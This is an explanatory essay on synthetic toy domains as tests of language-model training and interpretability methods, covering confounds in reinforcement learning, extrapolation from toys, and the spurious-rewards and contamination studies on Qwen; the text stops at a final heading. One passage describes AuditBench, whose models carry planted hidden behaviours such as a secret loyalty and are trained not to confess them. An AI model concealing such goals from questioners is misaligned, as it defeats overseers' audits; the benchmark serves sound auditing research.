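# Synthetic toy domains as tests of methods for training and interpreting language models

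## What is a toy domain, and what problem does it solve?

A toy domain is a small artificial task or dataset for which the experimenter writes the rules and therefore knows every right answer. Researchers use toy domains to test methods for training language models, overseeing them, or working out what goes on inside them. For example, RandomCalculation is a collection of generated arithmetic problems for testing reinforcement learning. Other researchers plant known features in artificial data to see whether sparse autoencoders (networks meant to break a model's internal activity into readable parts) recover them. Others build small question sets to test debate, in which AI systems argue before a weaker judge.

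The need for such tests arises in ordinary work. Suppose a team trains a language model on mathematics problems with a new method and tests it on AIME 2024, a set of thirty competition questions. The model scores about 29% both before and after the training, and nobody on the team can explain why.

Something close to this happened with Open-RS1, which belongs to a family of small reasoning models. Their developers had reported gains of 10–15% from reinforcement learning. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) retested Open-RS1 under standard conditions in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*. It averaged 28.9% on AIME 2024 over ten runs, while the model its developers had started from averaged 28.7%.

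### Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Training usually begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. Most of the model's knowledge comes from this stage, and outsiders can rarely inspect the text. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked answers.

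Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model without worked answers. The model generates its own answers, a reward function scores each one, and an update makes the high-scoring answers more likely. In mathematics, a program can set the reward by comparing the final answer with an answer key. GRPO, an algorithm that many of these experiments use, samples a group of answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If the answers are all wrong or all right, none scores above the average, and the model learns nothing from the question.

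### Seven explanations for a flat score

The new method may be unsound. For example, its update rule might favour long answers over correct ones. The team wants to test this explanation, but at least six others would also account for the flat score.

The pretraining data may be contaminated with the test questions. If so, the model's first score is already too high, and a real improvement can raise it only a little. With natural data, researchers cannot remove the contamination to measure its effect. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) therefore reports an experiment that adds contamination on purpose, training the same model with and without the leaked material and comparing the two versions after fine-tuning or RL.

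Some questions may have no agreed answer. "How many days lie between Monday and Friday?" could be answered with three or four, but the answer key lists only one. Such problems were common enough that Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, revised examples from fifteen popular benchmarks to remove ambiguity and wrong labels.

Or the optimisation may have become unstable, so that the model improved for a while and then got much worse. One cause is that RL systems often use one piece of software to generate answers and another to update the weights, and the two round numbers differently. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that GRPO with the common number format BF16 collapsed after peaking at 73% training accuracy in one software framework and 84% in another. Training was stable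 with FP16, a format of the same size that keeps three more bits of precision. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives stronger causal evidence by using an answer generator whose probabilities match the trainer's bit for bit. A 30-billion-parameter model's training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 with the standard generator, whereas it reached 0.753 with the matched one. The study changed only the generator, so the rounding difference was enough to cause the collapse.

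The model may be too weak for the task. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, pretrained models of 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, a typical academic budget. The models were given the birth years of three people, and told that each of three other people was born in the same year as one of the first three. They could only guess the second group's birth years. Two methods that both leave a model guessing will look equally good, even if one is better.

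The metric may also be noisy. On a thirty-question test, one lucky answer raises the score by 3.3 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models twenty times each, changing only the random seed used to sample the model's words, and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points on small benchmarks. Retraining adds more noise. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports three fine-tuning runs, identical except for the seed, that scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. No change to the data or recipe in that study had an effect as large as the gap between those runs.

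Finally, the prompt format may have changed between the two tests. Many models are fine-tuned on questions inside a chat template, a fixed wrapping of markers and instructions, and lose accuracy without it.

These explanations can overlap. In the fine-tuning run that scored 68.7, the model failed to produce the requested answer line 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% in the two sibling runs, so part of what looks like bad luck may be a formatting fault. Their effects can also cancel out. If the method adds five points and a careless change of template removes five, the score stays the same and the team discards a method that works.

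### Confounds and validity

The training procedure here is the *method under test*. A *confound* is any factor other than the method that could produce the same observed success or failure. Statisticians use the word more narrowly, for something that influences both the treatment and the outcome. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) gives calendar time as an example. Newer models tend to have both newer architectures and training data closer to the benchmarks, so if they score higher than older models, the cause may be the data rather than the architecture.

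The same work defines the quantity the team is after. Write ψ for the training recipe, *a* for the change to it and *y* for the outcome, with ∅ for no change. The effect of the change is then

τ(*a*, *y*; ψ) = E[*y*(*a*) | ψ] − E[*y*(∅) | ψ],

where E is the average over whatever randomness the recipe leaves uncontrolled. The team in the puzzle has one draw from each side of the subtraction. Whether a handful of draws is enough to estimate the averages is a matter of *statistical validity*.

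*Internal validity* is how well an experiment shows that the stated cause produced the effect in that experiment. *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans* (2024), a study of shortcuts in benchmarks, defines it similarly, as attributing outcomes to the factor under investigation without interference from confounding variables. *External validity* is how well a finding about the recipe someone studied applies to the recipe they care about. For toy domains, this means *transfer*, or whether the finding also holds in language models trained on natural data. *Construct validity* is whether the measurement captures what the researcher meant by a term such as "reasoning".

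*Ground truth* here means a correct answer, feature or algorithm that the experimenter knows by construction. This is stricter than the usual sense, which includes answers from human annotators, because annotators infer their answers and may get some wrong.

### Building a clean toy task

One toy domain uses an invented operation, written @. For whole numbers from 0 to 96, *a* @ *b* is the remainder when 3*a* + *b* is divided by 97. The model receives a chain such as 5 @ 12 @ 40 and must compute the result from left to right. The first step gives 3 × 5 + 12 = 27. The second gives 3 × 27 + 40 = 121, which leaves a remainder of 24.

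Because the experimenter knows the rule, a three-line program can check both the intermediate 27 and the final 24. Checking the intermediate value catches a model that reaches the right answer through incorrect steps. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) counts a solution to its synthetic arithmetic problems as correct only if every step and the result match the known solution.

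Each question must also have only one right answer. Without the words "from left to right", a reader could start with 12 @ 40, which gives 76, and then compute 5 @ 76, which gives 91. Both 24 and 91 would then be defensible. Mano, a modular-arithmetic task that Allen-Zhu designed to test how well a model manipulates stored knowledge, avoids this ambiguity by writing each operator before its operands, which allows only one reading.

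A task is solvable for a particular model if an answer exists and the model can reach it at least sometimes. For the @ task, the experimenter can draw, say, forty answers at each chain length and keep the lengths where the model is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Qi and colleagues did this with natural problems. They sampled forty answers to every question in MATH, a standard mathematics dataset, and kept the 1,460 questions that their starting model got right between 20% and 80% of the time. An algorithm passes their test if its training accuracy settles above a high threshold, such as 95%. They regard failure as a strong sign that the algorithm is ill-suited, but they don't treat a pass as a guarantee of wider success. Their view of failure looks a little too strong given their own results, since GRPO collapsed on this dataset in BF16, yet the differences between algorithms nearly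 vanished in FP16. Selecting solvable questions removed one confound, but rounding errors could still make an algorithm fail.

The experimenter should be able to vary one factor at a time. Lengthening the chain makes the @ task harder while the numbers, instructions and answer format stay the same, although the control is not perfect because the prompt also gets longer. Zhang and colleagues used this kind of control to study RL. Their generator sets the number of arithmetic operations separately from the story around them, such as one about a zoo or a school. They pretrained a model on problems with two to ten operations, then applied RL at different difficulties. On problems within the pretraining range, RL made the first attempt more reliable but did not raise pass@128, the share of problems the model solves at least once in 128 attempts. When the RL problems had eleven to fourteen operations,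 just past that range, pass@128 rose on the harder problems. Earlier studies had disagreed about whether RL teaches models anything new, and these results suggest this may be because they used problems of different difficulty.

The model is unlikely to have memorised results for @, because the operation is invented. There are also 97⁵, or roughly 8.6 billion, chains of five numbers, and a program can draw the test set from them after pretraining has finished. But Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) point out in *SynthWorlds* that a model that fails on unfamiliar material may be unable to do the reasoning, or may only lack the background knowledge it normally relies on. To address this, they build two sets of documents with the same structure, one with real names and one with invented names (Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent), and subtract the score on the second from the score on the first.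 The difference measures how much familiarity helps. A tester of @ could do something similar by also testing the model on chains of ordinary sums of the same length.

The last requirement is that training runs take little enough compute to repeat. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, the standard deviation between runs was 4.4 points. Averaging ten independent runs would reduce the standard error to 4.4/√10, or about 1.4 points. Ten runs are practical for a tiny network on the @ task but would take a lot of compute for the 35-billion-parameter model in that study. Generating thousands of test questions also takes almost no compute. For a model that gets half its answers right, the standard error from the choice of questions alone is about 9 points with thirty questions and half a point with 10,000.

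### Toy domains, small models and models with known parts

People use "toy" to describe several things that offer different kinds of control. A toy domain is a kind of task. A researcher can give the @ problems to even the largest model available, but then loses control over what the model learned beforehand.

A small model is a kind of network, and it may well have been trained on ordinary web text, with all the unknowns that brings. König and colleagues discuss small models as proxies, which developers train using a large model's recipe and a fraction of the computing power, then extrapolate from the results. They cite one team that predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from proxies trained with a thousandth of the computation. They also note that such predictions often fail when the recipe changes, and that a small model cannot reveal an ability that appears only in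 larger ones. Zhang and colleagues combine a toy domain with a small model, a 100-million-parameter network trained only on synthetic arithmetic.

In a semi-synthetic model, researchers know the algorithm inside the network because they trained the network to implement it. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) choose an algorithm, assign its steps to components of a transformer (the standard architecture for language models), and train the network by gradient descent, the usual process of small corrections to the weights. During training, they replace a component's activity with its activity on another input, and penalise the network if its output doesn't change as it would in the algorithm. Swapping the activity of a component with no assigned step should leave the output unchanged. The resulting weights look much more like those of an ordinary trained network than the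 mostly zero weights produced by compiling a program directly into a transformer.

Experimenters know much less about a real language model with a planted behaviour than about a model trained on a toy domain. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) introduced 56 such language models, each with one of fourteen hidden behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty, and each trained not to confess when asked. The experimenters can mark an auditor's finding right or wrong because they know which behaviour they planted, but they don't know how the network stores it or what else the network may have learned. Auditors also found behaviours more easily in models trained on synthetic documents than in models trained on demonstrations, so an auditing tool's score depends partly on how the behaviour was planted.

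## What can a toy result prove about a method?

The team with the flat AIME score wants to know whether its method is unsound. Its reasoning might go like this:

1. If the method is sound, the data are clean, the answers are unambiguous, the optimisation is stable, the model is strong enough and the metric is accurate, then the score will rise.
2. The score did not rise.
3. Therefore the method is unsound.

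The conclusion does not follow, because the first two premises show only that at least one of the conditions is false, and the method's soundness is just one of them. Philosophers call this the Duhem-Quine problem, after the French physicist Pierre Duhem and the American logician Willard Van Orman Quine. Duhem argued, roughly, that nobody can test a theory in isolation, because every prediction also depends on other assumptions, such as the starting conditions. Quine counted even mathematics and logic among those assumptions. A machine learning team usually doesn't need to question logic, since the training code and the answer key are much more likely to be wrong.

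A toy domain makes most of the other conditions true by construction. The @ task, for example, rules out contamination and ambiguous answers, and removes most of the noise in the metric. It doesn't guarantee stable optimisation or a strong enough model, so the team still has to check those.

If the method fails anyway, the team has good reason to call it unsound in the toy domain. To conclude anything about language models, the team must also assume that a method that is unsound in the toy domain is unsound for language models too. Using a toy domain therefore replaces many doubtful assumptions with one, which may be just as doubtful.

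### An example with invented numbers

All the probabilities in this example are invented. Suppose the team starts out thinking that its method is as likely to be unsound as sound. An unsound method fails in a language model with probability 0.95, but a sound one also fails with probability 0.6, because so much else can go wrong. By Bayes' rule, after a failure

P(unsound | failure) = (0.95 × 0.5) / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) ≈ 0.61.

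The team has spent a lot of compute to move from 0.5 to 0.61.

In the toy, an unsound method fails with probability 0.9 and a sound one with probability 0.05. The same calculation gives a probability of 0.95 that the method is unsound in the toy after a failure, and 0.10 after a pass. Suppose that, whether the method is sound or unsound in the toy, there is a 0.7 probability that the same is true in language models. The probability that the method is unsound in language models is then 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 ≈ 0.68 after a toy failure, and 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.90 ≈ 0.34 after a toy pass.

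The team can also combine the two experiments. The last two rows below assume that if the team already knew whether the method is sound in language models, the toy result would not help it predict the language-model result.

| Evidence | Belief that the method is unsound in language models |
|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| Failure in a language model | 0.61 |
| Toy failure | 0.68 |
| Toy pass | 0.34 |
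| Toy failure and language-model failure | 0.77 |
| Toy pass and language-model failure | 0.45 |

The last row is probably the most useful to the team. If the method passes the toy test but fails in the language model, it is slightly more likely than not that the method is fine, so the team has reason to look for a fault elsewhere.

The agreement figure limits how much a toy result can change the belief about language models. Even a toy test that never made a mistake could not raise that belief above 0.70. If the agreement were 0.9, the imperfect test in the example would raise the belief to 0.86. If it were 0.5, the toy result would not change the belief at all. So after a certain point, repeating the toy experiment is less useful than finding out whether its results hold for language models. Researchers cannot calculate the agreement figure from the toy alone and would have to estimate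 it from methods they have tested in both settings.

### If a method fails when things are easy

In the example, toy passes and toy failures carry over equally well, but many researchers would say that failures should count for more, because a method that cannot handle clean data, exact answers and a known rule is unlikely to work on real text. This is often called a lower-bound argument, because the toy is meant to set a minimum standard. SynthSAEBench, a benchmark that tests sparse autoencoders on artificial data, relies on this argument. Qi and colleagues made a similar argument about their set of solvable questions.

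We can express this by replacing the single agreement figure with two. Suppose a method that is unsound in the toy has a 0.95 chance of being unsound in language models, and a method that is sound in the toy has a 0.5 chance. Before the toy test, the probability that the method is unsound in language models is then 0.73. Failing the test raises it to 0.93, and passing lowers it only to 0.54.

The 0.95 depends on an unstated assumption that the toy is easier than the real setting in every respect that matters to the method. A toy is easier in the respects its designer thought about, but it may be harder in others.

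One reason a method may fail on a toy task but work on natural ones is that the toy removes something the method needs. Natural problems often have several routes to the answer, and a model that has read a lot of text will sometimes find one. The @ task has only one route, and a mistake at any step normally makes the answer wrong. On long @ chains, every answer in a group could be wrong, so GRPO could fail there and still work well on school mathematics. Familiar names and facts can also help, which is why Gu and colleagues measured how much worse a model does without them.

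The toy model may also be too small. Researchers often pair a toy task with a tiny network so that they can do many runs. If the method relies on an ability that appears only in larger models, its failure in the tiny network doesn't show that it would fail in a larger one.

A fault in the training setup may have nothing to do with how easy the questions are, as with the rounding errors that made GRPO collapse in BF16.

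The argument is therefore only as strong as the case for its hidden premise. A researcher using it should list the differences between the toy and the target and explain why each one makes the method's job easier in the toy. That explanation is simple to give for the @ task's exact answers and clean data, but harder to give for its single solution route.

### Controls, and changing one thing

The worked example assumed that a sound method fails the toy test only 5% of the time. A team can't assume the same of its own test. If a bug in the answer checker made sound methods fail 30% of the time, a toy failure would raise the probability that the method is unsound in the toy to 0.75 instead of 0.95.

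A *positive control* is a case in which the experimenter already knows the test should come out positive. For the @ task, the team could train a model on worked solutions, which ought to raise its score. If the score does not rise, there is a problem with the model, the checker or the optimiser, and the new method's failure is weak evidence against it. A *negative control* is a case that should show no effect, such as training with random rewards. If the score rises there too, a rise under the new method is poor evidence that the method works.

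Varying one factor is the other main tool. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, used it to test a claim about scaling laws, the formulas that predict a language model's loss (its error in predicting the next token). The loss usually follows

L(*a*) = *ka*^(−α) + E,

where *a* is the number of training steps, the amount of data or the size of the model, E is the loss that remains however large *a* gets, and *k* and α are constants. This shape is called a power law, and there are at least three explanations for it. It could come from the training process, for example from the optimiser or the noise in it. Each token's loss could itself fall as a power law. Or the model could learn each token fairly suddenly, so that the total looks smooth only because different tokens have their turn at different times.

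Wang and colleagues favour the last explanation. In natural text they could measure when a model learned each token, but they could not easily change the mix of easy and hard tokens without changing anything else. They therefore used Mano, Allen-Zhu's modular-arithmetic task, in which longer expressions are harder. They built two training sets of 51.2 million examples, with lengths from one to ten. One had equal numbers of every length. In the other, the share of each length L was roughly proportional to 1/L², so the shortest expressions were about a hundred times as common as the longest. They kept the architecture, optimiser and number of training steps the same.

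With equal numbers of expressions of every length, the loss fell in a nearly straight line and showed no clear power law. Under both mixes, the model learned short expressions before long ones, and its loss on a single answer typically stayed high, dropped quickly and then levelled off. Wang and colleagues could closely reconstruct how fast the total loss fell from the times of these drops and one average shape for a drop.

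Within the toy domain, this result is strong evidence against the idea that every token follows its own power law. The optimiser alone also cannot explain a difference between the two loss curves, because both runs used the same optimiser. It may still matter, since a different optimiser might have changed both curves.

The experiment also has a small flaw, because for the skewed mix Wang and colleagues skewed the validation questions as well as the training questions. A validation set full of short expressions would change the shape of the average curve even if the model had learned every question at the same step as before. A further comparison avoids this problem by testing both models on the same 10,000 questions, with all lengths equally common. Among the 5,955 questions that both models learned during the measurement period, the two models' orders of learning correlated at 0.87. So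 the order seems to depend mostly on the questions, although it was less consistent for those the models learned late.

Another experiment in the study works as a positive control, although Wang and colleagues describe it as a stress test. They resumed training partway through with random wrong answers in 5% of the data. When the wrong answers went to questions the model still had not learned by the end of the original run, the validation loss barely changed. On its own, this could mean the measurement was too insensitive to detect bad data. But when the wrong answers went to questions the model had learned early, it forgot some of what it had learned and the loss rose. The measurement could therefore detect damage from that amount of bad data, which makes the earlier null result much more believable.

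### The extrapolator's circle

Even if the controls work and the toy result is solid, the team still has to justify extending it to language models. Daniel Steel, a philosopher of science, examined this kind of extrapolation in *Across the Boundaries* (2008), mostly with examples from biology and social science. Trott reviews the book in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* and argues that many problems in language-model research have the same form.

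Biologists study rats because they can't run certain experiments on people. But to show that the rat is a suitable stand-in, they seem to need to know how the cause works in people, and if they knew that, they would not need the rat. Steel calls this the *extrapolator's circle*. Khosrowi (2019) summarizes the problem in *Extrapolation of causal effects*. Suppose an experiment shows that X causes Y in one population by way of Z. Before applying the result to a second population, we want to know that X causes Z and Z causes Y there too. But if we knew both, we would already know that X causes Y in the second population, and the experiment would be unnecessary.

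Sparse autoencoders raise the same difficulty. Suppose one fails to recover features that researchers planted in artificial data. To conclude that it will also fail on a language model, we need to know that the model's real features are arranged something like the planted ones, which is what the autoencoder was supposed to help us find out.

Steel replies that researchers don't need to know the whole mechanism in the target. They can work out the mechanism in the model, then compare the model with the target only at stages where a difference is likely and would affect the conclusion. He calls this *comparative process tracing*. Late stages through which every effect must pass are especially useful to compare, because a difference at an earlier stage should show up there.

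His main example is aflatoxins, poisons produced by mould. They cause cancer in rats but apparently not in mice. People exposed to them have more liver cancer, but those populations also had high rates of hepatitis B, which causes liver cancer too. A trial on people would be unethical, so researchers instead compared how the three species process the poison. The first stage was similar in all of them, though faster in mice. In the second stage, mice detoxified the product very effectively, whereas rats and humans did not, so the researchers concluded that rats were the better guide to humans.

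The effect in rats might also be a lower bound for the effect in humans, because human cells had more of the resulting DNA damage than rats did. Trott cautions that the human cells were in a dish and the rat cells were in living rats, which might explain the gap.

*Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation* (2013), however, argues that comparative process tracing does not escape the circle. Steel's method begins by sorting the parts of a mechanism into those that are probably similar in the two species and those that may differ, which seems to require already knowing a good deal about the target. *Redefining Representativeness of a Sample in Causal Terms* (2025), for example, judges that worms are a good model for the effects of alcohol on people, but it relies on earlier studies that had already found similar causes at work in both.

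Khosrowi's objection is narrower. He distinguishes explaining an effect that has already occurred in the target from predicting the effect of an intervention nobody has yet tried there. He thinks comparative process tracing is hard to use for prediction, at least when the only evidence from the target is quantitative observational data, because the relevant stages may not be observable until after the intervention.

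This distinction helps the team, because its method has already failed in a language model and it is trying to explain an effect it has observed. A team that uses a toy to decide whether to try a method at all has the harder job of making a prediction. Unlike the biologists, both teams can experiment on the target as much as their budget allows, but they often don't have the right answer to compare the results with.

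The scaling-law study shows how to do the comparison well, although Wang and colleagues don't describe it in these terms. After the arithmetic experiments, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens of mixed text and code, and looked for the same intermediate steps. The losses on individual tokens again fell fairly suddenly. The drops had similar shapes, and their timing again reproduced the rate at which the total loss fell. Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because the timings came from curves fitted to the same losses. Replacing all the individual shapes with one shared shape lost little accuracy, which is more informative.

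They also tried to speed up training in both settings by showing the model more of what it was about to learn. On the arithmetic task, the model reached its target 2.3 to 5.6 times sooner, depending on the stage of training. On real text, the validation loss fell 11% faster. We shouldn't read too much into the exact ratio between these gains, because on real text they could reweight only whole samples, not single tokens. Still, the method helped in both settings, but the gain was so much smaller on real text that the toy result would have been a poor guide to its size.

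### The dispute among interpretability researchers

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out the algorithms inside neural networks, have argued about toy problems for years. In *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda gave two main reasons to study toy language models with only a few layers. The first is that some of their circuits recur in larger models. The best example is the induction head, which helps a model continue a sequence it has seen earlier in the text. Nanda and his colleagues found it in a two-layer model, and then in every model they examined. The second is that toy models let researchers find out which of their techniques work. Nanda was less enthusiastic about networks trained on purely algorithmic tasks, but he thought they were a good place to check a technique, because the researcher knows the right answer.

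Nanda worked out that a small network does modular addition using trigonometric identities, but he guessed that none of those details would carry over to other problems. He also warned that some techniques generalise poorly from toy models, and he has called it a crucial mistake to write a detailed research proposal about toy models without a step for checking the result in real models.

Stephen Casper, then a PhD student at MIT, was more critical in a series of blog posts that he discussed in an interview with Filan (2023). He argued that toy tasks have simple solutions, so a person can guess the algorithm and then confirm that the network uses it. But people train neural networks for problems that nobody knows how to solve with a simple program, and the hard part there is coming up with the right hypothesis, which toy tasks let researchers skip. Casper also complained that papers rarely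 explained how they had chosen their tasks, so a reader couldn't rule out that the choice had made the results look better. He thought toy problems took up far too much of the field's effort, though he didn't want to abolish them. He set two of his own, in which the solver had to recover a labelling program from a trained network. He admitted that these were still toys, though the solver had not chosen the task.

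One reader replied that many toy problems in science had led to theories useful in the real world. Casper agreed but said that about six years of work on circuits had shown no clear trend towards competitive engineering tools. Another reader defended toys as a way to screen immature ideas with little effort, since researchers can discard the ones that don't scale. Another argument is that researchers studying a real model often examine its behaviour on a narrow set of inputs, and on other inputs overlapping features may become active and invalidate the explanation. With a toy model, they can check the explanation against everything the model was trained on, although it remains unclear what they can learn from this about larger models.

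Casper's main objection weakens the evidence from passes much more than the evidence from failures. In the earlier example with invented numbers, if simple solutions let an unsound method pass the toy test half the time instead of a tenth of the time, a pass lowers the belief that the method is unsound in language models only from 0.50 to 0.44. A failure still raises it to 0.66, compared with 0.68 under the original assumption. So we learn little when a method explains a toy network only because a person could guess the answer, but we should still worry about a method that fails to explain such a network.

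His objection also applies more to some uses of toys than to others. A trivial solution is a serious drawback when researchers study a toy network to learn how language models work. It matters less when they want to check whether a tool gives correct results, because they need a network whose algorithm they already know, and a simple algorithm may be the only kind they can be sure of.

Nanda's position has since moved closer to Casper's. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes how his team gave up its more ambitious reverse-engineering goals and turned to proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for safety problems, on current models. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* likewise urges researchers to analyse problems that matter, and not only toy problems chosen to show off a method. Results on current models require much less extrapolation to the target,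 but researchers usually have to give up some ground truth to get them, as AuditBench's developers did.

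## Did the training method work, or did the model already know the answers?

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the model's answers and sets the reward, so developers don't have to train a second model to judge them. The reward is usually 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else.

GRPO measures how far each answer's reward lies above or below the group's average. In a group with rewards *r*₁ to *r*_G, answer *i* has the advantage

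*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean(*r*)) / sd(*r*).

If four answers earn 1, 0, 0 and 1, their advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. The update makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely.

Suppose the program ignores the answers and tosses a coin for each one. It will penalise correct answers as often as it rewards them, so the model should learn nothing about mathematics. A run with random rewards can therefore serve as a negative control for RLVR, but when researchers ran one in 2025, the scores went up.

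### Random rewards that raised the score

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model from Alibaba, and tested it on MATH-500, 500 problems from the MATH dataset. The model scored 49.4% before training. The researchers changed only the reward.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
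| The model's own most common answer before training | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Gains of 15 to 20 points also appeared when each answer was rewarded at random with a 70%, 30% or 0.1% chance instead of 50%. When the chance was zero, nothing changed, because every advantage was zero.

Rewarding answers by coin toss or rewarding wrong answers brought little improvement to Meta's Llama 3 models or the Allen Institute's OLMo 2, and sometimes made them worse. Many researchers had been testing new reward schemes mainly on Qwen models. A team that tested only on Qwen could have credited its scheme with a large improvement that random rewards would have nearly matched.

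Shao and colleagues suggested that training had brought out a habit the model already had. Before any RL, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers contained Python code, although the model could not run code and had to make up the output. It got 60.9% of those answers right, but only 28% of the others. (A table in the paper gives 35%, but only 28% fits the overall score.) Under the spurious rewards, the share of answers with code rose to about 90% or more.

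Shao and colleagues tested this idea by making models begin every answer with a sentence saying they would use Python. Without any training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose by 15 points, while that of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fell by 21.6. Rewarding boxed answers also stopped helping Qwen once the reward excluded answers with Python. But rewarding wrong answers raised the MATH-500 score just as much with Python excluded, so code was only part of the explanation. Shao and colleagues presented the code explanation as a case study.

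### Had Qwen seen the test?

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, compared two other explanations. One was contamination. If Qwen's pretraining data included MATH-500 problems and solutions, spurious rewards might prompt the model to retrieve memorised answers. The other was strong mathematical ability, which might let Qwen benefit even from noisy updates. They reasoned that ability should also help on problems the model had never seen, whereas memory should not.

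The first check for signs of memorisation was to give models only the beginning of a problem. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. Even from the first 40%, Qwen completed 39.2% of the problems. On a May 2025 version of LiveMathBench, released after Qwen2.5, neither model completed any problem from its first 60%.

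Qwen could also answer questions when given only part of the text. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it answered 53.6% correctly, compared with 2.4% for Llama3.1-8B. This comparison exaggerates the difference, since that version of Llama answered only 1.6% of the complete problems correctly. The instruction-tuned Llama is a fairer comparison, with 43.6% correct on the complete problems and 15% on the shortened ones. But Qwen's result on AIME 2024 is hard to explain without memorisation, because it got four of the thirty questions right when given the full text and four when given only the first 40%.

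These results leave little doubt that Qwen had seen much of MATH-500, but they don't show that the leak caused the gains from random rewards. To test that, Wu and colleagues needed problems that could not have leaked.

### RandomCalculation

They wrote a generator that starts with whole numbers from 0 to 100, along with fractions, squares and cubes made from them. It then joins shorter expressions into longer ones by addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. The resulting dataset, RandomCalculation, has twenty sets of 1,000 problems, with one to twenty steps. One of the five-step problems is

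45² − (94/6) / ((76/4) / (19/5) − 35³) + 81²,

and the answer is 8586.00036544592.

A model will rarely get so many decimals exactly right, so with an all-or-nothing reward nearly every answer would earn 0 and GRPO would have little to learn from. Wu and colleagues gave partial credit instead. For a model's answer *a* and a true answer *b*, the reward is

*r* = 1 − 0.5 · min(|*a* − *b*|, 1) − 0.5 · min(|*a* − *b*| / (|*b*| + ε), 1),

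where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose the true answer is 8 and the model answers 8.5. The absolute error is 0.5, which costs 0.25. The relative error is 0.5/8, or 0.0625, which costs another 0.03. The model therefore earns about 0.72, where an all-or-nothing reward would give it nothing.

This formula gives wrong answers substantial credit when the true answer is large. In the five-step example, a model that skips the middle term and answers 8586 scores 0.9998, and one that answers 8000 scores 0.47.

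Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately on the five-step and ten-step sets, using 700 problems from each for training and 300 for validation. With the correct reward, the model improved steadily and eventually outperformed the best of sixteen attempts by the untrained model. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct never exceeded that level.

Training with random rewards was unstable. Qwen improved slightly on the five-step problems, which Wu and colleagues attributed to learning the answer format, but these gains faded on the ten-step problems.

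Inverted rewards quickly ruined the model's performance. An inverted reward is one minus the correct reward, so 8.5 in the example above would earn 0.28 and a wild guess would earn 1, which teaches the model to miss by as much as possible. The wrong-answer reward in *Spurious Rewards* was much milder, because it rewarded plausible wrong answers from the model itself, many of them close to the truth. So the collapse under inverted rewards doesn't contradict the earlier result.

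### What else changed with the new domain

Wu and colleagues concluded that their results ruled out the ability hypothesis and pointed to contamination. That conclusion is too strong, because RandomCalculation differs from MATH-500 in more than its novelty. Most MATH-500 problems require the model to find a method, whereas RandomCalculation supplies the method and tests long arithmetic with decimals. Wu and colleagues also changed the reward from all-or-nothing to partial credit and reported average reward instead of accuracy.

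The new reward formula cannot explain why the coin toss stopped working, since a coin toss is the same in both domains. But it makes the sizes of the gains hard to compare, because a model can earn more partial credit without getting more answers right.

The change of task is a more serious confound. Random rewards may encourage a habit that helps with competition problems, such as writing out the calculation in Python. That habit might help little when the problem is already a bare calculation. If so, random rewards would fail on RandomCalculation even if no MATH-500 problems had leaked.

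A better experiment would vary leakage and the kind of task separately.

| | Leaked problems | New problems |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | MATH-500: the coin toss adds 21.4 points | AIME 2025: weak and spurious rewards change the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points |
| Generated arithmetic | The missing control | RandomCalculation: small, unstable gains from the coin toss |

Researchers could test the missing condition by continuing to pretrain a model on half of the RandomCalculation problems, with their answers, and then training it with random rewards. The task, reward and metric would be the same for both halves. If the model improved only on the leaked half, contamination would be enough to produce the effect.

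Researchers could also keep using competition mathematics but avoid leaked answers by changing the numbers in MATH-500 problems and checking the answers as before. If random rewards raised the score on the original problems but not on the altered ones, memorised answers would be the likely cause. Shao and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B already stays accurate when the numbers change, so it has probably learned more than a list of answers.

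AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 come close to this second control, since the competition keeps the same form each year. Rewarding answers by coin toss and rewarding wrong answers each added 10.2 points on AIME 2024, where Qwen could complete some of the problems from memory. Both added much less on AIME 2025, which was written after the model's training data ended. This supports contamination as the explanation, but with thirty questions a year, the difference is only two or three questions.

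### How much of the gain is formatting?

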